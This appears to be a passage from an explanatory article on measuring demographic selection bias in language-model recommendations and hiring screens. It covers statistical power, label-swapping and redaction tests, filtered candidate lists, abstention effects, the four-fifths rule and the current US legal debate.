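A common target is 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the preference is real. At the 5% significance level, the true score must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power). Detecting an NSD of 0.04 therefore requires a standard error of 0.04/2.8, or 0.0143. With 5 women's papers in a list of 20, a quota of ten and independent random picks, the NSD for one list has a standard deviation of 0.265, so the test needs (0.265/0.0143)², or roughly 340 lists.

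The number depends heavily on the make-up of the lists. In this table the quota is always ten.

| Length of list | Papers in the smaller group | Standard deviation of NSD for one list | Lists needed for an NSD of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.23 | 260 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.26 | 340 |
| 48 | 24 | 0.28 | 400 |
| 48 | 8 | 0.38 | 710 |
| 48 | 2 | 0.71 | 2,480 |

Detecting a score half as large takes four times as many lists, so detecting an NSD of 0.02 would take about 1,380 lists of the second kind.

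Rotating the names through the same papers can lower these numbers, because differences in relevance then add less noise. Suppose a model always picks seven of the 20 papers, never picks another seven, and chooses three of the remaining six at random. Four groups of five papers take turns carrying women's names, and those six papers are spread as evenly as possible among the groups. The variance of the pooled NSD is then a third of what it would be if all ten picks were random, and detecting an NSD of 0.04 takes about 110 lists, or 28 rotations of four lists each.

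However, names can now affect only the three open places. A preference that would produce an NSD of 0.04 if all 20 papers were in contention produces only about 0.013 here, which takes about 1,050 lists to detect. A study planned around a certain strength of preference, rather than a certain NSD, therefore needs more lists when relevance decides most of the picks.

Differences between articles also raise the number. Suppose the true NSD varies between articles with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the picks are otherwise random.

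| Lists per article | Articles needed for an average NSD of 0.04 | Total lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 4 | 135 | 540 |
| 8 | 92 | 740 |

Even with an unlimited number of lists per article, the study would need about 50 articles. Measurements from a small pilot study can replace these assumptions. The number of articles needed is then the variance of the pilot's article-level scores, multiplied by 2.8² and divided by the square of the NSD to be detected.

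## What a score can show about the model

When a score is further from parity than chance would explain, the cause could be the group label, the content of the items or the quality of the candidates. A model may mark papers down because they have women's names on them. It may prefer something that one group writes more often, such as long posts about politics. Or one group's candidates may suit the task better, so any competent selector would favour them. Both scores use only counts of selections and exposures, so any of these causes can produce the same score.

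### Swapping the labels and hiding them

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They gave GPT-3.5 each applicant's résumé and interview transcript and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as selection, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, although the estimates were imprecise. If a 4 also counted, the model selected White applicants more often than Black and Hispanic ones. With a cut-off of 3, all groups had similar selection rates. The direction of the racial gap therefore depended on the cut-off, and none of these figures could show whether the model was biased or the applicants differed in ability.

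The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns but described the same experience, so ability could not explain a difference in ratings. These labels affected the ratings. Across eight models, the women's versions scored moderately higher than the men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than the White ones.

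But hiding the names and pronouns of the real applicants hardly changed the gaps in GPT-3.5's selections. The labels had some effect, but most of the gap came from other differences between the applications. Those differences may include clues to race and gender, since a simple classifier could still predict both quite accurately from the redacted text.

| Cause of the gap | Swapping labels on the same items | Hiding the labels | Comparing items with similar content |
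|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Selections change | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
| Content | No change | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| Qualification | No change | Gap remains | Gap shrinks if the measures capture qualification |

None of these tests separates content from qualification, because in both cases the model is responding to what is in the item. The difference is whether the task calls for that response. A preference for posts about the news is reasonable if the task is to inform people, and harder to justify if the task is to entertain them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, argues that the question under civil rights law is likewise whether a hiring screen measures what the job requires. Answering it takes knowledge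 of the job, which the selection counts don't contain.

### Content preferences in post recommendations

The November 2026 experiment by Pagan and colleagues shows how large the effect of content can be. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked 10 posts from every list of 100. The researchers used six instructions, from a neutral "Rank these posts" to requests for popular, informative or debate-provoking posts. They also varied what the models saw:

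- the text alone
- the text and figures about the author, such as follower counts
- the text and figures about the post, such as likes
- the text and both sets of figures
- all of this plus nine facts about the author from a survey, including age, gender and race

When the models received only the text of the posts and the neutral instruction, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among rejected ones. The models also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. These preferences led to demographic gaps because groups differ in what they write.

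Pagan and colleagues measure each gap as the difference between a group's share of the selected posts and its share of the rejected posts. Multiplying that gap by 0.9 gives the difference from the group's share of the whole list. Converting this to an SRR or an NSD also requires the group's share of all the posts, which is assumed in the table to equal its share of the 1,000 authors. The gaps are averages for the text-only condition, and a positive NSD means the models favoured the group over everyone else.

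| Authors | Share of authors | Gap from rejected posts | Gap from whole list | SRR | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 18.0% | +3.5 points | +3.2 points | 1.18 | 0.10 |
| Aged 25–34 | 15.7% | −2.7 | −2.4 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Left-leaning | 20.4% | +3.8 | +3.4 | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 31.3% | −4.9 | −4.4 | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| Black | 8.6% | −2.1 | −1.9 | 0.78 | −0.13 |

Black authors have the smallest gap in points but the NSD furthest from zero, because they are the smallest group. On these figures, the models selected posts by Black authors at about 76% of the rate for posts by everyone else.

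The instruction mattered as much as the model. When the models were told to recommend posts that would provoke thought or debate, men's share of the recommended posts was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rejected ones, even though the models were given no names. On the same assumption, this is an NSD of 0.20 in favour of men, about eight times GPT-4o's average preference for men's names in He's study.

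To measure how much of the gaps the content explained, the researchers first fitted the conditional logit model with demographic features alone, then added topic, length, sentiment and other features of the text. Among the 78 initially significant demographic effects, the median coefficient fell by 32.8%. Twenty-five effects lost significance and three changed direction. For example, Claude's odds of selecting a man were at first about 11% higher than its odds of selecting a woman, but only about 4% higher after the text features were added. The disadvantage for Black authors remained significant only for Claude.

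The models saw only the text, so the remaining effects can't be responses to a stated label. They may come from unmeasured features of the writing or from clues to the author's identity. To test whether the models could pick up such clues, the researchers asked them to guess who had written each post. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude guessed race correctly for 79% of posts, but always answering "White" would have done equally well, and Claude recognised only 17% of the Black authors. This is weak evidence that clues to identity don't explain the effects, since a model may use information that it does not report when asked.

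Adding likes, retweets and follower counts widened most of the gaps. Adding the survey facts as well changed little. The experiment never added the survey facts to the text alone, so we can't conclude that labels hardly matter to these models. Labels might have had more influence on a model that had no popularity figures to use.

### Lists that another system has already filtered

In Johnson's example of an animal with three foods, leaving out the most common food changed another food's ratio from 1.43 to 0.59, so an apparent preference became an apparent avoidance. Something similar happens when a search system chooses the candidates given to a language model.

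Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a job. A search system retrieves 25 of the women and 75 of the men, and a language model picks four women and six men from these 100.

| Step | Women's rate | Men's rate | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search system retrieves 100 of 1,000 applicants | 5% | 15% | 0.50 |
| Language model picks 10 of the 100 | 16% | 8% | −0.33 |
| Whole process picks 10 of 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.20 |

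The process as a whole favours men even though the language model favours women. The first step selects men at three times the women's rate, and the model, which is the second step, selects them at half the women's rate. Rate ratios multiply across steps, so the men's overall rate is 1.5 times the women's.

Using the NSD instead of the SRR doesn't solve this problem. In Johnson's example, the rate ratio between the two remaining foods stayed the same because the ecologist removed a whole food and left the others intact. A search system removes some members of every group, at different rates, so it changes the rate ratio too. Johnson's remedy, described in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, is to rank the foods by use and by supply and compare the two rankings. The comparison keeps the foods in the same order of preference whether or not the common food counts as available. But it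 gives only an order, and it can't recover the candidates that a search system left out.

The choice of search system can greatly change the list a language model chooses from. Seshadri and colleagues put names from four groups on the same résumés and looked at which group had the most résumés in the top 10% for each job posting. With one company's model, White women were the largest group for 48% of postings and Black men for 4%. With another company's model, White men were the largest group for 73% and White women for 5%.

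LinkedIn's recruiter search first retrieves candidates who match the query, then ranks them. A method LinkedIn described in 2019 adjusts the ranking so that each group's share of the top results matches its share of the retrieved candidates, to within one person. If 30% of the retrieved candidates are women, for instance, the first 25 results should include seven or eight women. The ranking would meet this standard even if the retrieval step had missed most of the qualified women.

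In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues tested LinkedIn's rankings from outside the company, inferring gender mostly from first names. They could see only the retrieved candidates, so they used those as the baseline. In nearly every search, women had a smaller share of the first 25 results than of the full list. The gap had almost disappeared by about the hundredth result. A score for the first hundred would therefore have been close to parity, although recruiters usually start at the top and may never get that far. Women's shortfall was larger than the imbalance that rounding makes unavoidable in the first few places.

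### Letting a model abstain

Most of the tests so far force the model to choose. Castleman and colleagues also let nine models decline to choose between two résumés. When the models had to pick one of two equally qualified candidates, many favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones, though GPT-5 was close to even. The table shows how six of the models handled equally qualified men and women applying for software engineering jobs when the models could abstain. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

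| Model | Picked the man | Picked the woman | Abstained | Women's lead | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 43% | 18% | 4 points | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 42% | 31% | 15 points | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15% | 25% | 60% | 10 points | −0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 19% | 72% | 10 points | −0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 4% | 96% | 4 points | −1 |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 points | Undefined |

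Claude Sonnet 4 has the most extreme NSD possible, but it chose a candidate in only 4% of the pairs. Llama 3.1 8B has the same gap in percentage points, yet its NSD is close to parity. When a model must choose one candidate from every pair, the NSD equals the gap. If Claude Sonnet 4 had chosen at random in the other pairs, its NSD would have been −0.04. Reports of tests that allow abstention should therefore include the abstention rate and the gap in percentage points alongside the NSD.

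Castleman and colleagues also report that letting models abstain reversed the racial gap for software engineers, with White candidates picked more often than Black ones. This result is doubtful because their software engineer figures for race are identical to those for gender for all nine models, which suggests a copying error. They also write in the main text that Black candidates kept their lead when models could abstain. For nurse practitioner jobs, where the race and gender figures differ, GPT-4o Mini picked the Black candidate in 42% of pairs and the White candidate in 21%.

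A model can also have a small gap because it abstains too readily. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 98% of the equally qualified pairs of men and women. But when one candidate for a software engineering job had more of the relevant qualifications, it picked that candidate only 72% of the time, and most of its errors were abstentions.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule tests the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. With two groups, the rule's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to an absolute NSD of 0.111. The impact ratio is never above 1, so unlike the NSD, it doesn't show which group has the higher selection rate unless the report names that group.

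The ratio is very unstable when the numbers are small. In the list of 20 papers, selecting one more women's paper turns a failing ratio for women into a failing ratio for men. A model that picked ten papers at random from each such list would have an average impact ratio of about 0.65, because any departure from parity in either direction lowers the ratio. An even-handed model would pass the test 95% of the time only if the counts from about 22 lists were pooled.

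New York City has an audit law based on this ratio. As Gaebler and colleagues described it in 2024, Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate and publish impact ratios by race and gender. The law took effect in July 2023. It doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio, and employers decide whether it covers them. Only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

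The federal four-fifths rule is part of the *Uniform Guidelines* of 1978, whose future is uncertain. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for practices that disadvantage a group without a job-related reason (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

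The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies apply them. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that the EEOC also proposes to stop requiring employers to report their workers' race and sex, although some state laws may still require them to collect this data.

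Another article in the National Law Review explains that the opinion would require people who sue to prove that a specific employment practice caused the disparity. An impact ratio alone can't prove this. Swapping the labels could show that a hiring model responds to race or gender, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model penalises an irrelevant feature that is more common in one group's résumés.

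### When a small score matters

If two groups are equally numerous, an NSD of 0.01 gives the favoured group 50.5% of the places instead of 50%, or one extra place in every 200. Nobody would notice this in a single shortlist. But Behzad and colleagues cite LinkedIn's figure of seven people hired through its recruiting tools every minute, or about 3.7 million a year. One in every 200 of those jobs is about 18,000 a year.

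Small preferences also build up when candidates must pass several stages. If one group's selection rate is 5% higher than the other's at each of five stages, its members are 28% more likely to pass all five. The other group's impact ratio is then 0.95 at each stage but 0.78 for the whole process, which is below four-fifths.

The same multiplication occurs when past selections influence future ones. Suppose two groups start with equal shares of a list, the model selects one group at a rate 5% higher than the other, and each new list has the same make-up as the last set of selections. After ten rounds, the favoured group has 62% of the list. Real lists gain new items, which would slow the change. Pagan and colleagues did not test repeated rounds, but their results suggest how this could happen on social media. When the models could see likes and retweets, recommended posts came from accounts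 with an average of about 116,000 followers, compared with 57,000 when the models saw only the text. Recommendations bring more attention, which could lead to more recommendations.

Repeated searches can create a difference between groups that no single list shows. Behzad and colleagues ran the same LinkedIn searches on five consecutive days. Women who appeared in the first 25 or 50 results on the first day were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to be missing on later days. Two groups could have equal shares of the results every day even if individuals in one group stayed in the results for less time.

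A preference of this size may be much smaller than the effect of a typing error or a change in the order of the list. Those effects can just as easily keep someone from getting a job, but they fall on every group and largely cancel out over many decisions, while a group preference disadvantages the same people each time.

The average can also be small when models differ a lot. When Pagan and colleagues asked for posts that would be popular, the average gender gap across the three models was less than one percentage point. But GPT-4o Mini favoured women by 6.6 points, while Claude and Gemini favoured men. A platform would probably use one model, so the average would not describe what its users saw.

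### Proportional selection or selection on merit

The SRR and the NSD both treat equal selection rates as neutral. This is uncontroversial when an experimenter assigns the labels at random, since the groups then have the same merit on average. When the labels are real, selecting on merit can produce unequal rates.

Suppose a list has 5 papers by women and 15 by men, and 4 of the 10 most relevant papers are by women. A model picks 3 papers by women and 7 by men.

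| Baseline | Women's expected selections | Women's actual / expected | Men's actual / expected | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the list | 2.5 | 1.20 | 0.93 | −0.13 |
| Ten most relevant papers | 4 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.22 |

The model over-selects women by one standard and under-selects them by the other. The calculation is the same as for lists with different quotas, except that the number of each group's papers among the ten most relevant replaces the number expected if the model had no preference.

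The main argument for selecting on merit is that this is the model's task. A researcher wants the most relevant references, and an employer wants the person who can do the job. Equal selection rates don't guarantee either. A model that chose between two candidates at random would score a perfect 0 on the NSD but choose the weaker one half the time.

Merit is hard to measure. Under Castleman and colleagues' definition, a candidate with all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more should win, and candidates with the same relevant qualifications should tie. The definition doesn't rank a candidate with a better degree against one with more experience. Past hiring decisions are a poor guide to merit because they may be biased, and because employers never learn how well the people they rejected would have done. Scores from existing systems can mix merit with other things. LinkedIn's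 ranking, for example, combines estimates of how qualified people are and how likely they are to answer a recruiter.

Proportional selection does not need these measurements, which is the best argument for it when they are unreliable. LinkedIn's adjustment compares candidates' scores only within each group and fills each place from the group that is furthest behind its share. This protects a group's members if the scores understate their ability, but it sometimes passes over a stronger candidate if the scores are accurate.

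The legal objection to a proportional baseline is that it can become a quota. The Office of Legal Counsel, in an opinion quoted by The Washington Times (2026), calls the traditional approach "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate" and argues that it pushes employers to hire by race to avoid being sued. Burrows replies that the law protects qualified workers of every background from barriers that have nothing to do with the job. The guidelines do not require equal rates, and an employer can defend a test with a low impact ratio by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The disagreement is partly about whether employers will make that case or simply adjust their numbers.

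An analyst can often score a language model's selections against both the demographic make-up of the list and a merit baseline. For the merit baseline, independent experts can rate the papers' relevance without seeing the names, and the analyst can use their ten highest-rated papers. Agreement with the experts doesn't prove that the model is fair, because they may share its preferences for certain topics or styles. But if the model's selections match the experts' and still differ from the make-up of the list, the explanation is more likely to be in the list or the standard of relevance than in the model's response to names.
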